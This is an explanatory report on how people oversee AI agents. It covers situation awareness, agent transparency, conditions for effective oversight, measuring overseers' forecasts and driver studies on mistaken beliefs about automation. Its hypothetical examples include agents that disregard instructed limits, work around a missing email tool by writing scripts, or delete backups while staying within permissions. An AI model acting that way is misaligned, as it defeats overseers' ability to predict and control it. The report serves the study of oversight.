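# What overseers need to know about an AI agent's plans, beyond its limits

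## Situation awareness, agent transparency and the overseer's task

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Agents for office work and programming usually consist of a language model, which produces text, and software tools that act on that text, such as a web browser, a database or a command line. An overseer is the person responsible for watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. Overseers need to know an agent's limits, meaning what it cannot do, may not do or does unreliably. They also need some idea of its plan, meaning the steps it is disposed to take towards its goal, whether or not it has written them down. A person can know every limit and still have little idea of the plan. Researchers in aviation, driving and military robotics were studying what people must know about a machine they supervise long before language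 models existed.

### How an agent works, and what an overseer can do

A language-model agent runs in a loop. After receiving an instruction, the model may write a plan before it issues a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that makes ordinary software do something, such as run a search or change a file. The software returns the result as text, called the observation. The model then processes the instruction, the steps so far and the new observation to produce the next step, which may keep to the plan or change it. The loop continues until the model gives a final answer, reaches a cap on steps or cost, or a person halts it.

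Suppose a small firm asks an agent to remove duplicate customers from its database. The agent plans to find records with the same email address, merge each pair and delete the spare. Its first query returns 412 pairs, but some are couples who share an address, so it revises the plan to match on first name as well. Ten steps later it finds customers with open orders under both records, a case nobody foresaw. Its overseer knows that it has no permission to change the billing table, a limit that holds whatever the agent does. She also knows that its instructions forbid it to send messages to customers, which holds only if the agent complies. She can't tell from either limit whether it is about to delete the older record, delete the newer one, or stop and ask.

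*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar, defines oversight as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while the system runs, to reduce risks sufficiently. In the same report, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg lists the forms this can take. A person can approve each output before it takes effect ("human in the loop"), watch the process with the option of intervening ("human on the loop"), correct a result, or press a stop button. In the database case, the overseer can approve a deletion before it runs, watch by reading the log of tool calls and observations as it grows, or make a correction by adding an instruction or restoring a record.

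These activities demand different amounts of foresight. Someone who approves a deletion can see that action, though perhaps not what the agent will do next. Someone who relies on the stop button has to anticipate an irreversible deletion, because stopping the agent afterwards won't undo it. In *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee of the US National Academies considered systems that work too fast, or on too much data, for people to manage by hand. The committee wrote that people overseeing such systems are not expected to intervene before an error occurs, and can only switch the automation off or change its behaviour from outside.

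### The conditions for effective oversight

An overseer needs more than a stop button to be effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats oversight mainly as a way to reduce risk, and proposes four conditions that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for a person to do that effectively.

The overseer needs causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button, or an objection that everyone ignores by default, is only a "pseudo-option". She needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to decide. She also needs self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. A job can take that away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.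 Finally, she needs fitting intentions. Oversight can fail for lack of these even when the other three conditions are met, as when a racist who oversees a university admissions system overrides high rankings for applicants of colour.

Power, knowledge and self-control are also the usual conditions for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not specify how much is enough in a given setting.

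The conditions can affect one another. An overseer who has only seconds to react to a warning may not learn enough to decide well, and if the override is available for only a split second, she also loses the power to use it. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. This finding concerns how participants felt, and those without a choice may have known just as much. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to interface design and concedes that design has the least influence on intentions, because satisfying work may encourage good ones but cannot keep out a person who means harm.

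An overseer's knowledge of an agent's plan falls under what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. Most of what they list there concerns the present: what the system is doing, what state it is in, which risks exist, which interventions are available and what each would do. But they also require the overseer to know that a risk is imminent, which is a forecast. Their account does not break this forecast down further, but research on situation awareness does.

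### Endsley's three levels

The standard definition of situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley, a researcher in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. The National Academies quote her 1988 definition and label three levels in it. Level 1 is perceiving the elements around a person within some span of time and space, Level 2 is comprehending what they mean, and Level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future".

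A cyclist riding past a row of parked cars uses all three levels. She notices that one car's brake lights have just gone out and that someone is sitting behind the wheel (perception). She understands that the driver has just parked (comprehension). She expects the door to open (projection) and moves out from the kerb. Each level builds on the one before, so if she had missed the driver, she would have had no reason to think about the door.

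The cyclist also draws on things she knew before she set out, such as how car doors open and how carelessly people open them. The National Academies' committee calls this relatively stable knowledge a mental model and distinguishes it from the picture of the current situation, which a person has to keep updating. Much of what an overseer knows about an agent's limits is stable, and she can learn it from a manual or from earlier mistakes, but the agent's plan changes with each observation. The committee lists what people should be aware of in an AI system, including its goals, the status of its task, the validity of its data and its confidence. It lists the system's ability to perform the task separately from its projected actions.

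### The SAT model

Endsley's levels describe a person's awareness of a situation. A group led from the US Army Research Laboratory turned them into a guide to what a machine's display should contain. The group's paper, *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), defines agent transparency as how far an interface lets an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning process. The group also drew on an established framework for building agents out of explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Their SAT model sorts the information into three levels.

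| Level | Endsley: what the person does | SAT: what the interface shows | In the database example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perceives the elements of the situation | The agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | "Next: merge 380 pairs, delete the older record in each" |
| 2 | Comprehends what they mean | The agent's reasoning, and the constraints and opportunities it considers | "Matching on first name because couples share addresses; no access to billing" |
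| 3 | Projects what will happen next | The agent's forecast of outcomes, chance of success and uncertainty | "Table shrinks by 6%; small chance that an order loses its customer" |

Chen and colleagues had in mind displays with maps and icons for people who direct unmanned vehicles. At Level 1, a dashed line marks the route an agent proposes and turns solid once the operator confirms it. In one Level 2 design, the size of each vehicle's icon shows how soon the vehicle can reach the target, and the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle's equipment suits the task. An operator can see at a glance why the agent did not choose the nearest vehicle. Level 3 covers expected results, preferably with a range, and the agent's reliability.

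An agent's intentions and proposed actions are Level 1 information, while its constraints are Level 2. Its reliability and likelihood of error, which this report also counts as limits, are Level 3. Chen and colleagues list the history of past performance under both Level 2 and Level 3, so the categories overlap a little. Because intentions and constraints are on different levels, a designer could show an operator every constraint on an agent and leave out what the agent intends to do, or the reverse.

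Chen and colleagues allow for such partial displays. They write that their levels, unlike Endsley's, which build on one another, "are simply different aspects" of transparency, and that an operator may not need all of them. Someone short of time might decide well enough from the proposed action and the projected outcome, without seeing the reasoning in between. A later review of the model, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), explicitly describes the levels as independent.

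Although the three things can be displayed independently, they are connected inside the agent. The same review illustrates this with a vehicle that could drive to a tree or to a sign. Once it chooses the tree, it forecasts reaching the tree and not the sign. An obstruction on the way changes the forecast, and a failed forecast can make the vehicle replan. An operator who sees only the chosen destination may have no warning that it is about to change.

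More transparency should not always increase trust. If a display reveals that an agent is unreliable, Chen and colleagues expect the operator to trust the agent less, and they count that as a success. They classify the operator's decisions using signal detection theory. Accepting a correct suggestion is a hit, and overriding it is a miss. Accepting a wrong suggestion is a false alarm, and overriding and correcting it is a correct rejection. They add the case of an operator who rightly rejects a suggestion but then makes the wrong adjustment, since an operator can know that the agent is mistaken without knowing how to correct it. The extra information also takes time and effort to read, and experiments must determine whether it is worth them.

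### The agent's forecast and the overseer's forecast

Endsley's scheme and SAT both put projection at Level 3, so the two levels are easy to confuse. SAT Level 3 is the agent's forecast of the world. When a person is watching an agent, Endsley's Level 3 includes the person's forecast of what the agent will do.

An agent may forecast the world accurately when its overseer can't forecast the agent, and vice versa. The overseer of the database may read, and correctly believe, that the table will shrink by 6 per cent, yet not know which records the agent will delete. Or she may foresee exactly which records it will delete while the agent's estimate of the damage is far too low, in which case she ought to step in.

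An outcome forecast tells the overseer something about the plan behind it, as the example of the vehicle bound for the tree shows. It usually doesn't tell her much, since many different sequences of steps would shrink a table by 6 per cent. The list of proposed actions at Level 1 is the part of the SAT model closest to what she wants, but it helps her only as far as the agent sticks to it. Chen and colleagues describe an Army project on a robot that accompanies foot soldiers, in which the display used explicit states and actions generated by planning software. A language-model agent may not contain any such list, and even if it writes out a plan, it may depart from it after the next observation.

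### Is situation awareness a sound concept?

Some researchers reject this vocabulary altogether. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue that their field relies on everyday explanations that only look scientific. Their main example is complacency, the idea that people stop checking automation that works well. They write that such a "folk model" replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. It cannot be falsified, and people easily stretch it to situations it was never meant to cover. Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), in *Situation awareness*, an editorial on the dispute, describe the circular argument in which an error is explained by the operator's loss of situation awareness and is also the proof of that loss. Dekker has since added that the term encourages investigators to blame individuals and ignore faults in the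 system, a charge that Endsley rejects.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens answered the folk-model objection in 2008. They argued that a construct such as situation awareness is not a statement of fact, so it makes no sense to ask whether it can be falsified. Researchers can test whether measurements of it predict how people perform, and the three cited a large body of experiments supporting the construct.

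The evidence that situation awareness predicts performance is mixed. The National Academies cite a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which it did, but that count does not show how strong the link is on average. Bakdash and colleagues (2021) pooled 678 effects from 77 papers and found a mean correlation of 0.26, which corresponds to about 7 per cent of the variation in performance. Individual effects could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60, and they warn that better situation awareness may not bring meaningfully better performance. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), describes the association as moderate and positive.

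A weak average link is roughly what we should expect from the four conditions for oversight, since an overseer who foresees everything can still lack a working stop button. A high awareness score is therefore not proof of good oversight. The charge of circularity is easier to answer for projection than for awareness in general, because a researcher can ask an overseer what the agent will do next and compare the answer with the log, whether or not anything has gone wrong. This is close to what Dekker and Hollnagel themselves recommend, which is to put less weight on inferred states of mind and more on what people observably do.

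## How knowing an agent's limits differs from predicting its actions

A company's file server is almost full, and an administrator instructs an AI agent to free some space. At each step, the agent's permissions allow it only to list the largest files, delete temporary files, compress old logs, move a project folder to cheaper storage, or delete old backups. It cannot open the payroll folder. The administrator, who is also the agent's overseer, set these permissions and knows them by heart, but she cannot tell from them whether the agent will delete the old backups that night.

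### The set, the policy and the forecast

An overseer's knowledge of an agent's limits and her expectations about its actions are different mathematical objects. The agent's state, *s*, is all the information available to it at a given step. The limits define *A*(*s*), the set of actions open to the agent in that state. The agent's policy, π, is a probability distribution over that set, where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* next. The overseer's forecast, *q*(*a* | *s*), is her estimate of that distribution. The projection gap is the difference between π and *q*.

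If she knows the set, she knows that everything outside it has probability zero, but she still has to decide how to divide the probability among the actions inside it. With no other information, she might treat them as equally likely. Four steps with five possible actions each make 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 possible sequences. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits. Answering a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities removes one bit. For 625 equally likely sequences, the uncertainty is log₂ 625, or about 9.3 bits.

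Suppose she withdraws permission to move folders and to delete backups. The agent then has three possible actions at each step, which leaves 81 possible sequences, or 6.3 bits of uncertainty. She has ruled out 87 per cent of the original sequences but still has about two-thirds of her original uncertainty.

The number of bits depends only on how many actions remain. If she had instead withdrawn permission to list files and to delete temporary ones, she would also have been left with 81 sequences, but the agent could still have deleted the backups. Which actions she removes matters much more for safety, and if none of the remaining ones can do harm, she may not need a forecast.

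Learning about the agent's policy also reduces uncertainty. Suppose that at every step the agent has an 80 per cent chance of compressing logs and a 5 per cent chance of taking each of the other four actions. The uncertainty is measured by entropy, the average of log₂(1/probability) over everything the agent might do. Here it is 1.1 bits per step, or 4.5 bits over four steps. An overseer who knows these probabilities is less uncertain with all five actions open than one who has narrowed them to three but knows nothing else. She still can't be sure of the next action, because the policy is partly random.

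A confident forecast can also be worse than none. Suppose the overseer puts 80 per cent on deleting temporary files and 5 per cent on each of the other four permitted actions, but the agent usually takes one of those four. Her average surprise, calculated as before but with her probabilities inside the logarithm, is 4.1 bits per step. It would have been 2.3 bits if she had spread her forecast evenly over all five actions.

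All this assumes enforced limits, such as a missing permission. An instructed limit, such as an instruction not to delete backups, leaves the action possible but makes it less likely, by an amount the overseer has to estimate. If the agent disregards the instruction at one step in a hundred, independently each time, it has an 18 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 20 steps. Unreliability is another kind of limit, which concerns what happens after the agent acts. For example, an agent may be free to start a compression that it will botch.

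The 625 sequences also omit the server's possible responses. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) represents an agent's possible futures as a tree with choice nodes, where the agent selects an action, and chance nodes, where the environment determines what happens. If each of the five actions can either succeed or fail, the tree for four steps has 10,000 paths, or 13.3 bits of uncertainty if all paths are equally likely. An overseer who could predict the agent's choices perfectly would still have to predict how the server would respond.

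For some machines, a designer can write down the whole tree. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that older planning programs worked with predefined states and an enumerable set of actions. But a command line accepts almost any text, so the agent's five "actions" are five categories, each with countless variants. Lou and colleagues also separate uncertainty about what an agent will do within a run from uncertainty about whether its objectives, constraints and capabilities will stay the same between runs. A model update or a new tool can change which actions are available as well as how the agent chooses among them, so an overseer's knowledge of the limits can also go out of date.

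### How errors compound

An overseer who wants to leave the agent alone for the afternoon has to predict a whole run of actions. Suppose she predicts each action correctly 95 per cent of the time and her mistakes are independent of one another. Her chance of getting *n* steps in a row right is then 0.95 to the power *n*, which is 81 per cent for four steps, 60 per cent for ten and 36 per cent for twenty. To be right about 95 per cent of twenty-step runs, she would need to be 99.7 per cent accurate at every step.

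The convenient assumption that an overseer's prediction errors are independent from step to step is often a poor one. If she has misunderstood the agent's goal, she will probably mispredict many steps in a row. Suppose she predicts every step correctly in 95 runs out of a hundred and every step wrongly in the other five. Her accuracy is then 95 per cent both for single steps and for whole runs. If she instead makes exactly one mistake in every twenty-step run, her accuracy per step is still 95 per cent, but she never predicts a whole run correctly. Anyone who reports accuracy per step should therefore also report accuracy over whole runs.

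Errors compound when an overseer forecasts the whole run in advance. If she watches the agent and revises her forecast after each action, she remains 95 per cent accurate about the next one, however long the run. Compounding is therefore most harmful when someone approves a plan and then stops watching.

She may not need to predict the exact sequence either, only whether it will include at least one deletion of backups, as 369 of the 625 sequences do. Under the policy described above, with a 5 per cent chance of a deletion at each step, the probability of at least one is 19 per cent over four steps and 64 per cent over twenty. So she should expect a deletion by the end of a long run, even though one is unlikely at any given step.

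### What goes wrong when either is missing

An overseer may or may not know an agent's limits, and may or may not be able to predict its actions. Oversight can fail in a different way in each of these four cases.

| | She can predict the actions | She cannot predict the actions |
|---|---|---|
| She knows the limits | Unused foresight: she sees a harmful step coming but cannot or does not stop it | Permitted surprise: the agent does harm within its limits |
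| She does not know the limits | Misplaced approval: she expects the action but not that the agent will botch it | Blind supervision: she approves or refuses by guesswork |

An overseer fails to use a correct prediction of an agent's actions when another of Sterz and colleagues' conditions isn't met, for instance because the stop button is broken or the overseer's mind has wandered.

In a permitted surprise, the agent deletes the backups because that frees the most space. This breaks no rule, so an alarm that reacts to violations doesn't go off. An overseer who fears such a deletion but can't predict when it will happen may start halting the agent whenever it opens the backup folder, even just to list file sizes. Chen and colleagues class such needless overrides as disuse, a term they take from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who used it for the neglect of automation that works.

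Misplaced approval is less obvious, because the forecast is correct. Suppose the overseer has watched the agent for weeks and rightly expects it to compress the database logs next. She does not know that its compression tool corrupts very large files, so she approves the step. Chen and colleagues call such mistaken acceptance misuse. An overseer in the last cell can make either mistake and cannot tell which one she is making.

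Knowing an agent's limits helps overseers predict its actions, because it rules some out. But they learn little about the limits from predicting its actions correctly, since an agent that has left the backups alone for a hundred nights may have had permission to delete them all along.

### What a machine's intention could be

People often predict what others will do by working out what they intend. Whether an overseer can predict a machine this way depends on what "intention" means for a machine.

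Rao and Georgeff treat an intention as something engineers build into a system. One of their examples is an air-traffic system, then under test at Sydney airport, that estimates when aircraft will arrive and puts them in order for landing while the wind keeps changing. If such a system chose afresh at every step, the situation might change before it had finished calculating, but if it never reconsidered, it would carry out plans that no longer made sense. Their solution is to store the chosen course of action, which is the system's intention, and reopen the choice only after a significant change. The system also has beliefs (its information about the world) and desires (its objectives and their priorities). Chen and colleagues drew on this belief-desire-intention framework for the SAT model.

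A stored plan helps an overseer only if she also knows when the agent will drop it. Rao and Georgeff distinguish agents by how they commit to their intentions. A blindly committed agent rejects any new belief or desire that conflicts with its intention. A single-minded agent will drop an intention because of new beliefs, and an open-minded agent will also do so because its desires change. For example, the server agent might intend to compress the logs and then discover that they hold the only record of a recent fault. If it is blindly committed, it compresses them anyway. If it is single-minded, it may stop if the discovery means that compression won't achieve its aim, but it would not stop because of a new request to put speed before space. If it is open-minded, it might stop for either reason. On this account, once the overseer knows both the plan and the agent's rule for abandoning it,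 most of the remaining uncertainty is about the environment.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. An opponent could trace the electricity through its circuits (the physical stance) or follow its program, assuming it works as designed (the design stance), but the best chess computers were already too complicated for either. It works better to treat the machine as rational and work out which move would best serve its goals (the intentional stance). This method doesn't require the computer to have a stored plan, and the prediction is the same whether or not the computer "really" has beliefs and desires.

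The opponent has to work out the most rational move, given the machine's goals, constraints and information. An agent's limits are constraints in this sense, so an overseer who knows only the limits doesn't know the agent's goals or what information it has. In the server example, she would need to know whether the agent is trying to free as much space as possible or only enough to silence an alarm, and whether it has found out that the backups are the only copies.

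Dennett acknowledges that these predictions are precarious. The predictor may be wrong about the machine's goals or information. Several moves may be equally good, or the machine may be better than the predictor at finding the best one, which would be a problem for anyone overseeing an agent more capable than they are. Design flaws can also make the prediction fail. If the server agent deletes a folder because an early instruction has dropped out of the text it can process, no sensible goal will explain the deletion, and the overseer has to return to the design stance.

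The stance often predicts what kind of action an agent will take better than it predicts the exact action. A typical chess position offers many legal moves, but Dennett (1981) writes in *True Believers* that perhaps only half a dozen have any merit. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal, but narrowing them to those few requires understanding the opponent's aims. Dennett also writes that one can't foresee exactly what a stock trader will buy and sell today, but one can be very confident that a particular trader won't buy utilities. An overseer might likewise be sure that the server agent will deal with the logs before the project folders without knowing which log it will deal with first.

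One can attribute goals to anything. Dennett gives the example of the lectern in his lecture room, which behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay where it is. He answers that this attribution adds nothing, because everyone already knew the lectern would not move. Anyone can choose to adopt the intentional stance, he argues, but how well it predicts is a matter of fact. An overseer therefore needs to write down her forecast before the agent acts. If she waits until the backups are gone and then decides that the agent "wanted" to free the most space, the attribution has not helped her predict anything, just as with the lectern.

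A stored plan gives an overseer detail, but only if the agent has one and its actions depend on it. She can't assume either just because a language model has written a to-do list. The intentional stance requires no access to the agent's internals, but it works only if the agent behaves fairly sensibly. An overseer can reasonably use both, and look more closely when the written plan and the apparent goal suggest different actions.

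### Degani and Heymann's test

If a machine is simple enough to draw as a diagram, an analyst can prove that a person's understanding of it is adequate. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann set out a method for this in *Formal Verification of Human–Automation Interaction* (2002) and applied it to an airliner's autopilot. The analyst first diagrams every state of the machine and the events that move it from one state to another, including changes the machine makes on its own. The analyst then draws a second diagram, the user model, which contains the information the user gets from the manual and the display. Lastly, the analyst groups the machine's states according to the distinctions the user must make to do the task.

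The user model can be much cruder than the machine and still be adequate, as long as the user can always tell which group of states the machine is in and which group it will enter next. To check this, the analyst starts both diagrams in their initial states, feeds them the same events, and inspects every pair of states they can reach together. If the two states in a pair belong to different groups, the pair is an error state. The analyst also looks for state changes that appear in only one of the diagrams.

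A simple automatic cleaner can stand in for the server agent. It has four states: idle, first pass, second pass and purge. When the overseer presses Start, it begins the first pass and deletes temporary files. If the disk is still too full after that, it begins a second pass, and if that also fails, it starts the purge and deletes old backups. It returns to idle as soon as there is enough space. The display reads "Cleaning" during both passes and the purge, and according to the manual the cleaner repeats its work until there is room. But the overseer needs to distinguish the purge from the states in which the backups are safe.

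| Event | The cleaner's state | The overseer's model | Same group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer presses Start | First pass | Cleaning, backups safe | Yes |
| The pass ends and the disk is still too full | Second pass | Cleaning, backups safe | Yes |
| The pass ends and the disk is still too full | Purge | Cleaning, backups safe | No: error state |

Suppose the manufacturer corrects the manual and makes the display read "Purging" during a purge. The overseer now has a complete list of what the cleaner can do and can always see what it is doing, but the test still fails. When a pass ends with the disk too full, her model allows two next states, another round of cleaning or a purge, and the display does not show which will follow. She knows the cleaner's limits but cannot predict its next action. If the display instead reads "Pass 1 of 2" and then "Pass 2 of 2", her model has only one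 next state for each event, and she can press the stop button before the purge begins.

The method is exact and can be automated, but it examines the information available to users, not what they remember when they are busy. It also needs a finite diagram with known transitions. Nobody can draw one for a language-model agent with command-line access, so researchers have to test people's predictions directly.

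### Measuring an overseer's predictions

Endsley, whose three levels of situation awareness end in projection, also devised the best-known way of measuring them, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Experimenters freeze a simulation at random moments, blank the displays, and ask the operator questions at all three levels. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record and count an answer as correct if it falls within a set tolerance. The freezes have to be random because participants otherwise learn when to expect questions. The questions have to cover the whole situation because people start attending to whatever they are asked about.

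The interruptions may change the behaviour under study. Endsley had six former fighter pilots fly 90 simulated missions, some with a freeze, some with only the threat of one, and some with neither. The numbers of aircraft they shot down and lost did not differ significantly. This is reassuring, but six pilots are too few to rule out a modest effect.

The alternative is to infer awareness from what operators do, but actions don't always reflect awareness. In a 1993 simulator study by Midkiff and Hansman, airline pilots overheard radio messages suggesting that another aircraft was still on their runway. They often queried the controller or each other when they might have been expected to abandon the landing immediately. Someone watching only their actions could have concluded that they hadn't noticed. Asking people how aware they feel is even easier, but *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026),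 a review of 14 earlier reviews, found that self-ratings mostly do not match scores from methods like SAGAT and may reflect confidence instead. It recommends SAGAT as current best practice, despite concerns about its practicality.

An experimenter could adapt the technique to the server agent by pausing it before a tool call, hiding the log and asking the overseer which of the five actions comes next. Unlike in a cockpit, the experimenter can also copy the server and the agent's state and run the next step a hundred times. If the agent compresses logs in 80 of those runs, an overseer who put the chance at 80 per cent was accurate, even if the agent did something else in the run she was watching.

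SAGAT measures what a person can predict with a given display, while simulatability tests measure whether an explanation improves the predictions. In a forward simulation test, a person predicts a model's output for a new input. In a counterfactual simulation test, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for an altered version of the input. For the server agent, the person might be told that it compressed the logs when the disk was 85 per cent full, and asked what it would have done at 98 per cent. Counterfactual tests are directly relevant to oversight because an overseer needs to know what would change the agent's actions.

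Tests of whether explanations help people predict a program's behaviour are easy to get wrong. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested students on programs that classified film reviews as positive or negative and people's incomes as high or low. In their forward test, participants studied 16 examples of a program's behaviour and predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. The difference between the two rounds estimates what the explanations added. Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples separate from the test cases, because many explanations reveal the program's output. They also made participants answer every question, so that an explanation that covered only a few cases would not look better than it was.

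They also balanced the cases in which the program was right against those in which it was wrong. Otherwise a participant could score well by giving the true answer, without learning anything about the program. Tests of overseers can have the same flaw. If the agent usually does what a competent administrator would do, an overseer can score highly by taking the intentional stance and imagining a competent administrator. She will then fail to predict the agent's foolish actions, which are the ones where she most needs to step in.

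Hase and Bansal found that very few explanation methods clearly helped participants, and participants' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them. Researchers now apply these tests to language models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for instance, uses counterfactual simulation to compare models' own written explanations with verbal descriptions of which parts of the input mattered.

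Counting right and wrong predictions ignores how sure the overseer was. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, takes this into account. It adds up, over all the possible actions, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the action the agent took and 0 for the others. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong action.

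Suppose the overseer assigns a probability of 60 per cent to compressing logs, 20 per cent to deleting temporary files, 10 per cent to listing files, and 5 per cent to each of the other two actions. If the agent compresses logs, her score is 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.215. If it deletes temporary files, her score is 1.015. If the agent compresses logs in seven of ten such steps and deletes temporary files in the other three, her average score is 0.455.

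A score of 0.455 means little without a baseline. An overseer who knows only the limits and spreads her forecast evenly over the five permitted actions scores 0.80 whatever the agent does, so 0.455 shows some knowledge of the policy. With three permitted actions, the even forecast scores 0.67, so tightening the limits can improve an overseer's score even if she understands the agent no better. Even an overseer who knows the agent's exact probabilities will average 0.35 if it compresses logs 80 per cent of the time and takes each of the other four actions 5 per cent of the time.

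An overseer gets her best expected Brier score by reporting the probabilities she actually believes. But the score weights all actions equally, so failing to foresee the loss of the backups worsens her score no more than failing to foresee a harmless listing of files. An experimenter who cares about the backups should ask about them separately and score those answers on their own.

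## What happens when overseers are wrong about an agent's limits

The file server's administrator knew her agent's permissions because she had set them. Most overseers learn an agent's limits from a manual, a sales page or a few weeks of watching it, and some of what they learn is false.

### Four kinds of limit

An agent's capability limits are what it cannot do because the model lacks the skill or the software lacks the tool. Its permissions determine what it may read, change or delete. Its operating conditions are the circumstances its makers designed it for, such as a motorway with clear lane markings. Its reliability is how often it succeeds at tasks it is able and permitted to do, under those conditions.

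The people who run an agent can enforce a limit of any of these kinds, or they can merely instruct the agent to respect it. For the server agent, the difference might look like this:

| Kind of limit | Enforced | Only instructed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The software gives the agent no way to run scripts | "Do not write your own scripts" |
| Permission | The agent's account has no right to delete backups | "Do not delete backups" |
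| Operating conditions | A scheduler starts the agent only when no backup is running | "Wait if a backup is running" |
| Reliability | Separate software test-opens each compressed file and restores the original if the test fails | "Check every file you compress" |

Enforcing reliability doesn't make the agent any more skilful. It keeps some of the agent's errors from doing damage.

An overseer can be wrong about what an agent's limit is or about whether anything enforces it. She might think the agent can compress files of any size when it can't. Or she might know that the agent is not supposed to delete backups but wrongly assume that something would stop it.

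### How overseers come to believe something false

People overestimate what a machine can do when they generalize from its successes. *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021) reviews several driving studies that show this. One is a 2012 simulator experiment by Makoto Itoh on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the vehicle in front. Some drivers relied on it to brake harder than it could. Others expected it to brake for a vehicle that was already stationary. Itoh suggested that this was because they had so often seen it cope with vehicles that were coming to a stop.

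A driver who overestimates how hard an automated car can brake may trust it when she should intervene. She sees the car begin to slow behind a braking lorry, rightly concludes that it is trying to keep its distance, and leaves her foot off the brake pedal. The first second of braking seems to confirm that the car will slow down in time, but it can't brake hard enough.

Knowing that a machine fails can change how people use its output. In a simulator study by Bliss and Acton (2003), drivers learned beforehand how often a collision alarm would be right. Drivers whose alarm was right half the time responded to it less often, and generally less appropriately, than drivers whose alarm was always right. But they had fewer collisions and checked their mirrors more deliberately before swerving.

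An overseer who underestimates what an agent can do will be surprised when it does something she thought impossible. If she believes the server agent can't send email because it has no email tool, she won't check its log for messages. But an agent that can run scripts may be able to write one that sends email.

False beliefs about permissions often come from settings that nobody has tested. An overseer who wrongly thinks the agent lacks a permission will be surprised when the agent uses it. The opposite error leads to needless intervention, such as repeatedly halting the agent to protect backups that its account can't delete.

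When overseers are wrong about an agent's operating conditions, the display can be at fault. Banks and Stanton (2016) used a simulated car that prompted drivers to take over when it was having trouble driving. The interface left drivers confused about whether they or the car was in control, and nearly a quarter failed to regain control when prompted.

People's beliefs about a machine's reliability depend heavily on how it is first described to them. Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave drivers one of three descriptions of a cruise control: a correct one, one that left out its failures, and one that included problems that would never occur. The drivers' beliefs became more accurate with experience, but those who had started with false information needed more mental effort to correct them and ended up trusting the system less than those given the correct description. People also learn from experience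 only about the failures they encounter. In early simulator studies that Stanton and Young reviewed in 1998, 40 per cent of drivers could not step in quickly enough to avoid a crash when the cruise control failed.

### A study of 96 drivers

Most of these studies used simulators. Russell and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute ran an experiment in a real car that separated what drivers believed from what the car could do.

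In one experiment, 96 drivers used a 2015 Infiniti Q50 with steering modified to have two settings. On the high setting, the car stayed in the middle of the lane and handled most curves. On the low setting, it drifted between the lane markings and needed help with curves. Some drivers were trained for the better system and told they might have to intervene "in rare circumstances". Others were trained for the weaker one and told they would "likely need to intervene". Each combination of training and steering had 24 drivers, so half of the drivers had the wrong training. The cruise control was the same for everyone.

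The drivers spent about 45 minutes on public roads and then drove 12 stretches of a closed test track at 40 miles an hour, some of them while texting or watching a video. On the seventh stretch, they faced an unexpected hazard with no warning from the car. For half of them, a safety driver in the back seat used a concealed steering wheel to move the car across the lane marking. For the rest, the car in front swerved aside to reveal another that had braked to 20 miles an hour.

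On public roads, drivers whose training described the car as more capable had 3.1 times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel for most of a 15-second sample. The car's actual steering made no significant difference. Russell and colleagues conclude that these drivers were three times as likely to have their hands off, but this treats odds as probabilities. If 25 per cent of one group had their hands off, 3.1 times the odds would mean about 51 per cent of the other group did, or about twice the share.

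The evidence for this effect is also borderline. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.0, which would mean no difference, to 9.3, and the p-value of 0.048 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. There was an equally borderline difference just before the surprise, but training had no significant effect on drivers' hands on the other stretches of track. Russell and colleagues ran many such tests, so a few results this close to the threshold could be due to chance.

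On the test track, among drivers whose car steered well, those who expected good steering looked away from the road 6.4 percentage points more of the time than those who expected less, or about one extra second in every fifteen. Training that promised good steering had no such effect on drivers whose car drifted, perhaps because they could feel it drifting.

Neither training nor steering significantly affected how quickly drivers dealt with the surprise. In 13 cases, the driver had not reacted after six seconds and the experimenter stepped in. A modest effect may have gone undetected because 62 of the 96 drivers already had their hands on the wheel. With both kinds of training, some attentive drivers said they did not brake for the slow car because they wanted to "see what the car would do". The cruise control slowed the car in time, but these drivers were still waiting to find out what it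 would do when they might have needed to act. They could not have learned this from the training on the steering.

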